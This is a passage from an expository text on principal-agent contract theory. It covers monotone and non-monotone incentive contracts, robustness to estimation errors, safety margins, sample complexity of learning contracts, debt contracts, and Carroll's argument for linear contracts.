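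The theorem is hard to reconcile with Grossman and Hart's example. Suppose each of their three outcomes is spread evenly over a short interval, so that output is continuous. Each interval keeps the likelihood ratios of the original outcome, so the cheapest contract for action 2 doesn't change and still pays less in the top interval than in the middle one. This version has jumps in probability and only three actions, both of which Ke and Ryan's assumptions exclude. But it is not clear why smoothing the jumps, or adding intermediate actions too costly to tempt the agent, would make pay rise with output. A principal with continuous output should therefore compute the contract and check it against costlier actions rather than rely on the theorem to exclude them.

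Pay also rises with output if the agent has much more control over the outcome. Holmström attributes the complexity of optimal contracts to an imbalance between an agent who chooses one number and a principal who can set a separate payment for every possible result. Georgiadis and colleagues remove this imbalance by letting the agent choose any distribution of output, and they assume that a better distribution never takes less effort.

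If the agent can shift probability from higher outputs to lower ones without raising his costs, pay cannot fall as output rises, among outputs that occur. Suppose a lower output paid more than a higher one. The agent would raise his average pay by shifting all the probability from the higher output to the lower one, so the higher output would never occur. In the two-humped example, an agent with this freedom would turn every output of 5 into a 3.

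The size of each payment also has a different explanation. Take a project that succeeds with probability p, and let the agent choose p at a cost of p². If success gives him b more utility from pay than failure does, he raises p until 2p = b. A principal who wants a success rate of one half must therefore set b = 1. She has no use for a likelihood ratio, because the agent's marginal cost already determines the difference in pay. With more outputs, the condition becomes

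u(w(x)) = k(x) + m

for every output x that the intended distribution can produce. Here k(x) is the marginal cost to the agent of moving probability from the lowest output to x, and m is a constant. Under limited liability, the principal sets m as low as the floor on payments allows.

In the standard model, the agent can only work more or less, which changes the probabilities of all outputs together. The principal can therefore identify which outputs become more likely when he slacks. An agent with full flexibility can raise or lower the probability of any output separately, so no single pattern of outputs indicates slacking. The principal has to remove the temptation to adjust each probability by matching the marginal reward to the marginal cost, k(x). Because k(x) never falls as output rises, pay never falls either.

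Most real agents have less freedom than this, but they can do more than choose how much effort to make. A salesperson can't produce large orders at will but may be able to delay or cancel one, and Dütting and colleagues warn that a non-monotone contract would encourage this. If the agent can turn a better result into a worse one, a contract in which pay falls over some range of output was computed for the wrong set of actions.

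### The monotonicity puzzle in the laboratory

Non-monotone contracts are rare in practice, even though theory often recommends them. One possible reason is that people respond badly to them. *The monotonicity puzzle* (Brosig, Lukas and Riechmann, 2010) tested this in a two-period laboratory game. Participants acting as principals chose between two ready-made contracts, a monotone one and a non-monotone one that was optimal in theory. Participants acting as agents then made decisions under the chosen contract.

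Agents chose the action that maximised their own income more often under the monotone contract. But the non-monotone contract still earned principals more, even after accounting for agents' mistakes. Principals showed no clear preference for it. In an earlier working-paper version, Brosig and colleagues reported that roughly half of principals preferred the monotone contract. They call principals' failure to favour the more profitable contract the monotonicity puzzle.

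The result may depend on the game. *Experimental evidence on the appropriateness of non-monotone incentive contracts* (Brosig and Lukas, 2006) found that principals did choose the non-monotone contract in a simpler experiment with a similar choice. A later experiment, *Monotone vs. non-monotone incentive structures* (2018), again found that agents exerted more effort under the monotone contract and that principals who always chose the non-monotone one earned the most. Giving participants information about incentive compatibility increased effort only under the monotone contract, so missing information does not fully explain the agents' weaker response to non-monotone pay.

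In these experiments, principals received a finished contract and the correct probabilities. An employer would have to estimate the probabilities first and would lose some or all of the advantage if the estimates were wrong.

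## Testing how fragile the contract is

The employer can estimate that loss before anyone signs. She changes one input slightly, works out what the agent would do under the original contract, and recalculates her profit. Rare outcomes are a good place to start, because a contract may attach very large rewards or penalties to them.

### Penalties for rare outcomes

The extreme case is Mirrlees's scheme, which pays a flat wage but imposes a huge penalty if output falls below a very low cutoff. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999) gives conditions under which contracts can get arbitrarily close to the first-best, and Holmström explains why, using an example with two actions and normally distributed noise.

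Suppose that output has a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 if the agent slacks and 1 if he works. Working costs him 1 unit of utility. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With a cutoff of z, working lowers the chance of a penalty from Φ(z) to Φ(z − 1), so the smallest penalty P that makes him work satisfies

P·[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] = 1.

| Cutoff | Chance of penalty if he slacks | Chance of penalty if he works | Penalty, in utility | Expected cost to a working agent |
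|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 44 | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| −3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 31,600 | 759 | 0.024 |
| −5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1 billion | 3.5 million | 0.0035 |

A lower cutoff requires a harsher penalty but reduces the expected loss to an agent who works. That loss equals 1/(R − 1), where R is the chance that a slacker is penalized divided by the chance that a worker is. R is about 43 at a cutoff of −3 and 291 at −5, and it rises without limit as the cutoff falls. The principal must raise the flat wage to offset the expected loss, so lowering the cutoff saves her money and her profit approaches the first-best. She never reaches the first-best, because a completely flat wage would give the agent no reason to work, so no contract is optimal.

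The scheme depends entirely on the extreme lower tail of the distribution. In the next table, the two penalties stay fixed while the true standard deviation changes.

| True standard deviation | Cutoff −3: expected cost to a worker | Cutoff −3: expected penalty avoided by working | Cutoff −5: expected cost to a worker | Cutoff −5: expected penalty avoided by working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.32 | Almost 0 | 0.05 |
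| 1 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.0035 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.33 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 53 |

If the true figure is 0.9, working saves the agent much less than his effort cost of 1, so he slacks. If it is 1.2, he has a strong incentive to work, but the wage no longer compensates him for the risk, so he turns the job down if he knows this. The contract with the cutoff of −5 is closer to the first-best in theory but does worse in both cases. It does worse still if the noise isn't normal. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, a working agent's output falls below −5 about once in 215 attempts, and his expected penalty is about 16,000.

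No employer could correct these errors from experience, because an outcome that a worker produces once in a billion attempts will not appear in anyone's records. The principal can therefore check any contract by listing its largest rewards and penalties and counting how often she has observed the outcomes that trigger them. If she has never observed an outcome, the probability she assigned to it comes from the formula she chose for the distribution.

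### When an optimum exists

Holmström points out that the scheme needs a utility function with no lower bound. Logarithmic utility qualifies because it falls towards minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. For an agent with no savings, a utility penalty of 759 means dividing his wealth by a number with about 330 digits. If he has savings that the principal can't touch, the principal can't impose such a penalty.

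Suppose the harshest possible penalty is 10 units of utility. A cutoff scheme then needs a cutoff of about −1.21, and a working agent's expected penalty is 0.14. If the true standard deviation is 1.2, the expected penalty rises 2.4-fold, to 0.33. With a cutoff of −5, the same error raises it almost 300-fold.

*Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* (Kadan, Reny and Swinkels, 2011) proves that an optimal contract exists under general conditions if the agent's utility and the principal's losses both have a lower bound. If the agent's utility can grow without limit, the cost of providing it must also grow faster than the utility. The proof doesn't assume the MLRC or a valid first-order approach, but in some problems the optimal contract pays by lottery. Holmström (1979) guaranteed existence by limiting both the size of payments and how much they could vary across outcomes.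 Kadan and colleagues call the limit on variation ad hoc, because a contract that exceeds it might be better for the principal.

An optimal contract can fail to exist even without extreme tails. Moroni and Swinkels, in *Existence and non-existence in the moral hazard problem*, found examples that don't depend on unbounded likelihood ratios, even though the first-order approach is valid in them. If utility falls to minus infinity at a finite level of wealth, as logarithmic utility does, no optimal contract exists for some costs of effort.

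A numerical solver that divides output into a finite grid will return an optimal contract even when the original problem has none. To check for this, the principal can extend the grid to lower outputs and solve again. If the harshest penalty moves to the new edge and the wage bill keeps falling towards the first-best, the solution is an artifact of the grid, and she should reconsider how severely she could punish the agent in practice.

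### Ties and safety margins

An optimal contract usually leaves the agent indifferent between the intended action and at least one other, because if he strictly preferred the intended action, the principal could pay him less. On the first product line, the risk-neutral salesperson's $6,667 for a good month is just enough to make $2,000 of effort worthwhile. If effort costs him $2,010 instead, he slacks, and the company's average profit falls from $9,667 to $5,667. A payment of $7,000 would cost the company $167 more on average and would motivate him at any cost of effort up to $2,100.

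The convention that an indifferent agent picks the action the principal prefers is harmless when the principal knows every number exactly, since a tiny extra payment would then break the tie. When she doesn't, the extra payment has to be large enough to cover her errors.

The six-outcome example is more fragile because the agent is indifferent among all four actions. If action 3 costs him 2.01 instead of 2, he no longer chooses it, and the principal's payoff depends on which of the other three he takes.

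| Agent's choice | Principal's payoff under the original contract |
|---|---|
| Action 3 (intended) | 2.951 |
| Action 4 | 2.851 |
| Action 2 | 2.464 |
| Action 1 | 1.976 |

An error of half a per cent in one cost can therefore reduce the payoff by a third. If the principal had known the true cost, she could have adjusted the payments and earned 2.930.

A safety margin protects her against such errors. Suppose she requires the agent to prefer action 3 to every alternative by at least d. Each incentive constraint becomes stricter by d, and the dual prices give the cost of that. They were 9/11, 6/11 and 8/11, which add up to 23/11, so average pay rises by about 2.09d. The payments for outcomes of 4.9, 5 and 5.1 become

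- 0.145 + 4.36d,
- 3.927 − 2.18d,
- 2.036 + 5.09d.

A margin of 0.01 costs only 0.021 and avoids a possible loss of 0.975. The same method works for other linear programs of this kind. As long as the same constraints bind and the contract pays for the same outcomes, each unit of margin costs the sum of the dual prices.

A margin can also change which action the principal should ask for. To induce action 4 with a margin of d, she pays only for an outcome of 5.2, and average pay rises by just d. Action 3 is more profitable without a margin, but action 4 becomes more profitable once d exceeds about 0.058. The optimal contract then switches from one that pays nothing for the best outcome to one that pays only for that outcome. But the new contract pays about 9 for it, so an error in that outcome's probability matters more than twice as much as an error in any one probability under the original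 contract.

An error in an outcome's probability affects the agent's incentives in proportion to the payment for that outcome. Suppose payments lie between 0 and H, and the principal has put at most a fraction t of each action's probability on the wrong outcomes. Her estimate of how much the agent prefers one action to another is then off by at most 2Ht. In the six-outcome contract the largest payment is 3.927, so misplacing one per cent of each action's probability can shift the agent's preference by up to 0.079, far more than a margin of 0.01. Contracts that rely on rare events are especially sensitive to these errors because rare events need large payments to create incentives.

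### Approximate incentive compatibility

Under a given contract, an action is approximately incentive compatible, or δ-incentive compatible, if switching to another action would raise the agent's utility by at most δ. Researchers usually choose units so that average outcomes are at most 1, which gives a fixed δ the same meaning in different problems.

Whether such a contract is good enough depends on what an agent does when he could gain slightly by deviating. In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen assume he still takes the intended action. They argue that people sometimes give an employer extra work as a kind of gift, and that finding the best deviation takes effort. The assumption also makes some large problems tractable. If a salesperson sells many products and each possible set of products sold is a separate outcome, finding the exact optimum is computationally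 hard even with three actions. But for any fixed number of actions, an efficient algorithm finds a δ-incentive-compatible contract that earns the employer at least as much as the exact optimum.

*Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the agent chooses the action that is worst for the principal among those that give him within δ of his best utility. He might deviate from the predicted action because he misread the contract or because the principal misjudged his costs. This pessimistic assumption suits a principal who is testing for fragility.

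A simple repair works under either view. The principal adds to each payment a small share s of whatever profit she would have kept for that outcome:

new payment = (1 − s)·old payment + s·outcome.

Suppose that under the old contract the agent could gain at most δ by leaving the intended action. Under the new one he will leave it only if the gain, plus his share of any change in the principal's profit, is positive. Any action he switches to can therefore lower her profit, measured under the old contract, by at most δ/s. She then keeps a fraction 1 − s of that profit. If she sets s to √δ and her original profit was Π, she gets at least

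(1 − √δ)·(Π − √δ).

The repair guarantees that the agent takes an action nearly as good for the principal as the intended one, though it may be a different action. In the six-outcome example with the mistaken cost, sharing 1 per cent of the profit is enough to make him choose action 4 over actions 1 and 2. The principal's payoff is then 2.823, whereas without the repair it could be 1.976. If there was no mistake, he takes action 3 and the repair costs her only 0.03.

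The general guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that the best robust contract earns at least the usual optimum minus 2√δ plus δ, and √δ is much larger than δ when δ is small. If the usual optimum is 0.7 and δ is 0.01, the guarantee is only 0.51. They also construct problems with many actions in which the principal can barely do better than this bound.

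The principal can often do better by computing the best robust contract directly. For each pair of actions, Bacchiocchi and colleagues solve n + 1 linear programs, where n is the number of actions. They treat one action in the pair as the agent's best response and the other as the worst response he might choose. The number of programs grows with the cube of n, which is manageable. The corresponding problem in general leader–follower games, where the leader commits to a strategy before the follower responds, is computationally hard.

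### Estimating the probabilities

A principal who has calculated how much error the contract can withstand still has to know how accurate her estimates are. She needs accurate probabilities for individual outcomes, not just accurate averages, because the optimal payment for each outcome depends on how informative that outcome is about the agent's action. Dütting and colleagues describe this informativeness as "highly sensitive to the precise probabilities" in the distributions.

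One example of the problem is a seller of two products that both sell rarely. Extra effort makes the first product sell more often and the second less often, and the optimal contract pays the seller only when the first sells and the second doesn't. Until the principal has seen some sales by a hard-working seller, she can't tell which product to reward. The number of observations she needs to get close to the optimal profit grows at least in proportion to 1/√η, where η is the smallest non-zero probability of any outcome.

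They also prove that a certain amount of data is enough. Suppose the principal can observe the outcomes of each of n actions separately, perhaps from old projects that she supervised closely. With

3·ln(2n/(ηγ))/(ηε²)

observations of each action, she can compute a contract that is 4ε-incentive compatible and earns within 5ε of the optimum, with probability at least 1 − γ. With four actions, no non-zero probability below 0.25, ε = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 775,000 observations per action. Fewer may do in practice, since the formula has to cover the worst case.

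Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?*, combine estimation and repair in one procedure. The principal samples each action, computes the optimal contract as if the estimated probabilities were true, and then gives the agent an extra share ε/2 of the profit. With enough data, the result is probably within ε of the best contract whose payments don't exceed a cap H. The number of observations needed per action grows with H²/ε⁴, so doubling the cap requires four times as much data and halving the error requires sixteen times as much. The cap doesn't exclude the true optimum if H is at least 1/η, but when some outcomes are rare, learning a contract with such a high cap takes a lot of data.

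Most employers can't observe actions even in old data, so they can only offer contracts and observe the outcomes. Chen and colleagues show that the number of trials needed still grows only polynomially if costlier actions produce better outcomes, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, and effort has diminishing returns. Their bound grows as m¹¹H¹⁰/ε²⁰, where m is the number of outcomes, H is the cap and ε is the error. For three outcomes, a cap of 1 and an error of 0.1, that is more than 10²⁵ trials before constants. This is an upper limit, and better algorithms may need far fewer.

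### Learning when profit jumps

Without such assumptions, trial and error is difficult because the principal's profit can jump when a small change in pay makes the agent switch actions. A company that tries a grid of payments may test a contract very close to the best one and still find that the agent chooses a different action and profit is much lower.

Regret is the total profit lost over T rounds by having to learn the best contract instead of using it from the start. In *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) found that with m outcomes, regret must grow as T^(m/(m+1)) in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. With two outcomes this rate is T^(2/3), compared with T^(4/5) for the best previous general guarantee, proved by Zhu and colleagues in 2023.

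The average loss per round is then about 1/T^(1/(m+1)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the loss to 0.1 takes about 1,000 rounds with two outcomes, 10,000 with three and 10 million with six. Dividing performance into finer categories can improve the best possible contract, but that contract takes longer to find.

The new algorithm relies on the fact that raising the payment for success never makes the agent less likely to succeed. Any jump in the success rate is therefore upwards, and a graph of the success rate against the payment looks like a staircase. Profit can jump as the payment changes, but it changes continuously along the staircase if the vertical steps are included. Ai and colleagues measure position on the staircase by adding the payment to the success rate, and they extend this to several outcomes. The algorithm picks target values for the sum and, after each outcome,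 adjusts the payments to move towards the target. It then spends more rounds on the targets that earn the most.

The problems that force regret to grow this fast have only one type of agent and finitely many actions. Each differs from a common baseline only in the cost of one action, the same kind of change that disrupted the six-outcome contract. To find the best contract, the principal must locate the small region of payments where the agent takes that action.

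A principal needs less data to choose a contract from a simpler family. One line of research assumes that the principal will face agents drawn from a population and already has full information about a sample of them. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) shows that a more flexible family can contain better contracts but requires a larger sample to choose among them. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (2026) proves that for linear contracts, which pay a fixed share of the outcome, the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of actions or outcomes. The principal can choose the share that would have earned the most from the agents in the sample.

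### Fragile payments and fragile payoffs

Two principals with slightly different estimates may compute very different contracts, though neither will necessarily lose much money. Payments are fragile if a small change in the estimates greatly changes the optimal contract. The payoff is fragile if a contract computed from slightly wrong estimates earns the principal much less than the best contract would have.

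The risk-neutral salesperson now has a third product line, where effort again costs $2,000. Low effort gives the same probabilities as before: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two analysts' estimates of the probabilities under high effort differ by two percentage points.

| | Poor month | Fair month | Good month | Optimal contract | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High effort, first analyst | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | $8,000 for a fair month only | $4,400 |
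| High effort, second analyst | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.37 | $11,765 for a good month only | $4,353 |

The optimal payments change completely, but the lowest possible wage bill changes by only $47. Each contract's payoff is also fragile. If the company uses the first analyst's contract and the second analyst is right, effort raises the salesperson's average pay by only $1,840, so he slacks and the company earns $4,600 instead of $8,347.

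A payment of $9,000 for a fair month would leave a safety margin. Under either estimate, it makes effort worth at least $2,070 to the salesperson and keeps the company's profit within $550 of the optimum. Only the recommended payments are still fragile, because the analysts would still recommend opposite contracts, but the company can use this one without knowing which analyst is right.

Paying $5,000 for any month that is fair or better costs less. Both analysts agree that high effort raises the chance of such a month from 0.5 to 0.9, so their disagreement doesn't affect the salesperson's incentives. Average pay is $4,500, at most $147 above the minimum. The company should still add a margin in case both analysts are wrong about the 0.9 chance or the cost of effort.

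A principal can find out which kind of fragility she faces by computing a contract for each plausible set of inputs and then calculating the profit from every contract under every set. If the contracts differ but all earn nearly the maximum under every set, only the payments are fragile. This is often true of moderate payments for very rare outcomes, because they hardly affect average pay or incentives. If some combinations lose a lot of money, she should look for a margin or a different contract that avoids the loss.

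Such a contract exists if the errors are small enough. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that the profit from the best robust contract changes continuously with δ and approaches the usual optimum as δ goes to zero. The sudden losses therefore come from using a particular contract that leaves no room for error. But δ measures error in the agent's utility, and large payments can turn a tiny error in a probability into a large δ. With Mirrlees's penalty of 3.5 million, an error of one in a million in the probability of the penalty shifts the agent's expected utility by 3.5, more than three times the cost of effort.

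## Choosing a simpler rule: monotone, debt and linear contracts

A principal who doubts her estimates can also give up the exact optimum and choose from a simpler family of contracts. Which family suits her depends on whether she worries that the agent might tamper with the output, time his effort to hit a target, or have options she doesn't know about.

### When the agent can change the output

An agent who can destroy output will do so wherever pay falls as output rises, so the principal loses nothing by considering only monotone contracts. Under this restriction, the principal in the six-outcome example switches to the contract that pays 8.8 for an outcome of 5.2, and her payoff falls only slightly, from 2.951 to 2.888.

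But an agent whose project yields 5.1 can now add 0.1 of his own money, report 5.2 and collect 8.8. To prevent this, the principal can require that her share, output minus pay, never fall as output rises. An extra dollar of output then earns the agent at most a dollar, so he cannot profit by adding money. The same restriction removes the principal's temptation to sabotage the project, because lower output never leaves her with more.

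In 1990 Robert Innes showed that this pair of restrictions leads to debt. His agent is an entrepreneur and his principal an investor. Both are risk-neutral, and neither can lose more than the project yields, so pay must lie between zero and the output. Suppose that output is exponentially distributed, with an average of $50,000 if the entrepreneur slacks and $100,000 if he works hard, and that hard work costs him $20,000. The likelihood ratio rises with output, so a dollar of pay creates the most incentive at the highest outputs. Without the restriction on her share, the investor therefore lets the entrepreneur keep the entire output if it reaches about $293,000 and pays him nothing otherwise, which costs her about $21,000 on average.

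An entrepreneur who can borrow money for a day can avoid paying the investor anything under this contract. Whatever the project yields, he uses the loan to top it up to $293,000, receives the whole sum, repays the loan and keeps everything the project produced.

If the investor's share can never fall as output rises, pay can rise by at most a dollar for each dollar of output, and she has to choose where it rises. Suppose she promises one more dollar whenever output exceeds some level t. The average cost of this promise, in dollars, is the probability that output exceeds t under hard work, and the incentive it creates is that probability minus the probability under slacking. Each dollar of average cost creates 63 cents of incentive when t is $100,000 and 86 cents when t is $200,000. Under the MLRC, the incentive per dollar always rises with t, so pay should stay at zero up to some level and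 then rise as fast as the restriction allows. In this example, the investor takes the first $149,000 and the entrepreneur keeps the rest, so the contract is a debt with a face value of $149,000. Average pay is about $22,500, only $1,500 more than under the contract that a short loan can defeat.

The risk-neutral salesperson's contract already has this form, since the $6,667 paid for a good month is what remains after the company takes the first $13,333. In the six-outcome example, the best contract that satisfies both restrictions is a debt of 2.35, which induces action 3. No contract that satisfies them can induce action 4, because it raises the average outcome by only 0.1 and costs the agent 0.2 more.

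*The form of incentive contracts* (Poblete and Spulber, 2012) shows that the optimal contract depends on whether the return to incentives, which the paper calls the critical ratio, rises or falls. Debt is optimal if the ratio rises. If it falls, the agent should keep every extra dollar up to a cap and none above it. *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2021) extends Innes's result to agents who know more than the principal about their own costs and chances of success. If these agents would all agree on which of any two contracts gives the stronger incentive, the principal should offer them all the same debt contract. With a menu, each agent could pick the contract that pays him the most for what he was going to do anyway.

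Debt suits a risk-averse agent badly, because he gets nothing when output is too low to cover the repayment and bears all the risk above that level. It also doesn't explain why firms sell shares as well as borrow. *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems* (2024) offers one explanation. If the agent faces a capacity constraint, the best contract combines debt with some outside equity, and the people running the firm keep the remaining shares.

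Debt also rewards gambling. An entrepreneur who owes $149,000 and is sure to produce $100,000 keeps nothing. If he can swap that output for an even chance of producing nothing or $200,000, he keeps $25,500 on average, and the investor's average receipts fall from $100,000 to $74,500. A fixed share of output would give him no reason to swap, because it pays him the same on average either way.

### When the agent can see his progress

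A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target can track his sales during the month. If he has already reached the target, or is far from it with the month nearly over, he may hold back orders to get a head start on the next month. Holmström describes this gaming as common. Under a linear contract, one more sale is worth the same to the salesperson however much he has already sold, so he has no reason to move it to another month.

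In 1987 Holmström and Milgrom built a model in which linear pay is exactly optimal. In each period the agent sells one unit or nothing, and he chooses his effort after seeing all earlier results. The principal pays him at the end and may base his pay on the entire history, including the order of the sales. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion and his cost of effort is monetary, so his past earnings do not affect his willingness to take risks. The principal therefore faces the same incentive problem in every period, and the best contract always offers the same base pay and the same bonus, so total pay depends only on the number of sales.

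As the periods get shorter, total output approaches a normal distribution whose average the agent controls. Mirrlees's rare, enormous penalties no longer work here, because an agent who can see his progress can relax once he is safely above the cutoff.

The linear model also gives a simple formula for the agent's share. Let pay be αx + β, where output x has mean e and variance σ², and let effort e cost the agent c(e). With a coefficient of absolute risk aversion r, he values the contract as much as a sure payment of

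αe + β − ½rα²σ² − c(e).

The third term is the cost of bearing risk. The agent raises his effort until its marginal cost equals his share, so c′(e) = α, and a small increase in α raises effort by 1/c″. The fixed payment β only divides the surplus, so the principal chooses α to maximise e − c(e) − ½rα²σ². At the best share, the value of a little more effort, (1 − α)/c″, equals the cost of the extra risk, rασ². Hence

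α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″).

Suppose effort e costs the agent e²/200, with money in thousands of dollars, and his risk aversion r is 0.04. He would then pay about $2,000 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $10,000. If output has a standard deviation of $50,000, he should get half of each extra dollar. If better measurement halves the standard deviation, he should get 80 per cent, because the same share exposes him to less risk. The larger share makes him work harder.

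The share depends on three numbers, and small errors in them change it only slightly. But linearity depends on the assumption that every period is alike. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, argues that this assumption, rather than robustness to the agent's many strategies, produces the linear result. If effort mattered more near a deadline, the best bonus would differ from period to period. Holmström and Milgrom thought that linear rules were popular because they are robust, but suspected that this point "cannot be made effectively in any traditional Bayesian model". In such a model, the principal assigns probabilities to everything she does not know.

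### When the agent has unknown actions

Carroll's model drops those probabilities. The principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions and has no idea how likely the others are. She judges each contract by its guarantee, the lowest average payoff it could give her whatever other actions the agent can take. Both parties are risk-neutral, payments cannot be negative and no action has a negative cost.

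Suppose she knows of one action, with average output R and cost c, and pays the agent a share α of output. He can always take the known action, so whatever he does must leave him with at least αR − c. His average pay is at least that much before costs. For every dollar he receives, she receives (1 − α)/α dollars, so her average payoff is at least

((1 − α)/α)·(αR − c) = (1 − α)·(R − c/α).

This expands to R + c − (αR + c/α). The bracket is smallest when its two terms are equal, which gives α = √(c/R) and a guarantee of (√R − √c)². The table shows how the guarantee varies with α when R = 4 and c = 1.

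| Agent's share | Principal's payoff if he takes the known action | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 |

A share of one quarter just covers the agent's cost of the known action, and it would be the best share if his only alternative were to do nothing. But it leaves him no surplus, so he would switch to any free action that produced even a little. A share of one half leaves him a surplus of 1. He would then switch only to a free action that produces at least 2 on average, in which case the principal gets at least 1.

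If she knows several actions, she bases the share on the one with the largest √R − √c, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. An action with an average output of 9 and a cost of 4.5 creates a surplus of 4.5, compared with 3 for the action in the table, but basing the share on it guarantees her at most 0.77.

Many non-linear contracts also offer some guarantee, but Carroll proves that none offers a better one than the best linear contract. If we plot any contract's pay against output, each action's average output and average pay give a point in the convex hull of the curve, the region formed by averaging points on it. Let v be the agent's utility from the best known action. He will only take actions whose average pay is at least v. Among the points in the region that meet this condition, let Q be the one that leaves the principal with the least. Apart from some special cases, Q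 lies on the upper-left edge of the region, where the agent is paid the most for the least output.

The new contract is a straight line that touches the region at Q and lies on or above the whole curve. It never pays less than the old contract, so the known actions still give the agent at least v, and he still demands average pay of at least v. Along the line, the principal's profit rises with the agent's pay. Her payoff is therefore at least what it was at Q, so the line's guarantee is at least as good as the old contract's. If the line pays a fixed sum when output is zero, she can drop that sum without changing what the agent does, which leaves a linear contract.

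Replacing a bonus contract with a linear one can raise the principal's guarantee. Suppose the known action costs the agent 1 and produces 0, 4 or 8 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, and the principal pays a bonus of 2 for any output of 4 or more. The agent gets 1.5 on average, or 0.5 after costs. He would get the same from a free action that produced 4 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, but the principal would then get only 0.5. The linear contract with the same payments for outputs of 0 and 4 pays half of output, so it pays 4 instead of 2 for an output of 8. This doubles the agent's surplus from the known action, so a free action must now produce twice as much on average to tempt him. The principal's guarantee rises from 0.5 to 1. No bonus for reaching 4, whatever its size, guarantees her more than about 0.54.

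In this example only linear contracts are optimal, because the known action can produce every possible output. If it could produce only 0 or 8, a bonus of 4 for an output of 8 would also guarantee the principal 1.

### How pessimistic the principal should be

The worst case in Carroll's theorem is an agent who can produce a substantial output at no cost. Most employers would consider this far-fetched, and guarding against it can lead to strange advice. The company in the sales example knows that low effort brings in $7,000 at no cost, while high effort brings in $13,000 at a cost of $2,000. By Carroll's formula, high effort can guarantee the company only about $4,800, so it should pay no commission and accept $7,000. If the agent has no other actions, a commission of one third would earn the company $8,667.

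Carroll replies that the principal doesn't have to be as pessimistic as the theorem first suggests. It still holds if the agent has at most one unknown action. It also holds if the principal knows that producing a given average output must cost at least a certain amount, provided that this minimum is a convex function of average output. But the unknown action must be able to take almost any form. If the principal is sure that it closely resembles the known ones, linear contracts may no longer be best.

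Two other assumptions matter as much. Without limited liability, the principal could sell the project to the agent and guarantee herself the whole surplus of the known action, which is 3 when R = 4 and c = 1. If the agent could gain a great deal from a harmful action, such as stealing the output, there might be no contract that guarantees her anything. Carroll also warns economists not to cite the theorem to justify assuming linear contracts in models where the principal knows every action, because the best share is generally different there.

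The principal must also know what at least one action costs the agent, which few employers do. Antic and Georgiadis, in *Robust Contracts*, study a principal who instead has data on how agents performed under several contracts she has tried. Her best guarantee comes either from a mixture of those contracts and a linear one or, as is usual in practice, from the most profitable contract she has tried.

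*Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that a principal who wants the highest worst-case payoff should choose her contract partly at random, because this can guarantee her more than any single linear contract. Suppose again that R = 4 and c = 1, and that she tosses a coin to decide whether the agent's share is 0.5 or 0.45. With a share of 0.5, the unknown action that hurts her most is a free one that produces 2. With a share of 0.45, an action that produced less would hurt her more, but the agent would not choose it if a free action that produced 2 were also available. The worst-case output is therefore 2 under both shares. She keeps 1 half the time and 1.1 the other half, so her guarantee rises to 1.05.

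Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find the best lottery of this kind. If U(α) is the agent's utility from the best known action when his share is α, the highest possible guarantee is the maximum of

U(α)/(−ln(1 − α)).

In the example, U(α) is 4α − 1, and the maximum is 1.53, at a share of about 0.62. The principal draws the share at random between zero and 0.62, and about half the draws fall below 0.38. This guarantees her 53 per cent more than the best fixed share does. The gain can be arbitrarily large when the known action's cost is close to its output.

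The lottery weakens the case for one fixed share but not for linear pay, because every contract in it is linear. It helps only if the agent's options are settled before the draw. If the principal fears that the worst action will appear in response to whatever share she draws, she gains nothing from drawing at random. The lottery should help an employer hiring one person from an existing pool of workers, because the draw can hardly affect what that person is able to do. But it could give two people doing the same job very different shares.

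### When the principal knows only average outputs

Dütting and colleagues consider a principal who knows the agent's possible actions, the cost to him of each and the average output of each, but not the probabilities of individual outcomes. She judges a contract by its worst case over all distributions with those averages. A linear contract gives her the same expected payoff under every such distribution, because average pay depends only on average output. Dütting and colleagues prove that no contract with non-negative payments has a better worst case than the best linear contract.

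*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo 2026) gives a short argument for linear contracts. Whatever an action's average output is, the distribution might put all its probability on the worst and best possible outcomes. If every action works this way, only the contract's payments for those two outcomes matter. A straight line through the two payments gives the agent the same average pay for each action as the contract does, so the principal's payoff is also the same. The line gives her this payoff under every other distribution with the same averages, while the contract may do worse under some of them. If the worst outcome is zero, she can then subtract any fixed payment, leaving a linear contract. If the line slopes downwards, she does at least as well by paying nothing.

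The six-outcome contract pays nothing for an outcome of 1 or 5.2, so it would give the agent no incentive if those were the only outcomes that ever occurred. In the worst case, the free action sometimes produces a 5, for which the contract pays 3.927, and every other action produces only 1 or 5.2. The agent then takes the free action and collects about 0.99 on average, which leaves the principal with 1.02 instead of the 2.951 she expected. A contract that pays about 67 per cent of any output above 1 would give her 2.31 under every distribution with the same averages.

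In these worst cases, profit is either very low or very high every month. A company that knows its average monthly profit for each level of effort must have seen many months, so it would have noticed such a pattern. The theorem is most convincing when the averages come from a source such as an industry benchmark rather than a record of individual outcomes.

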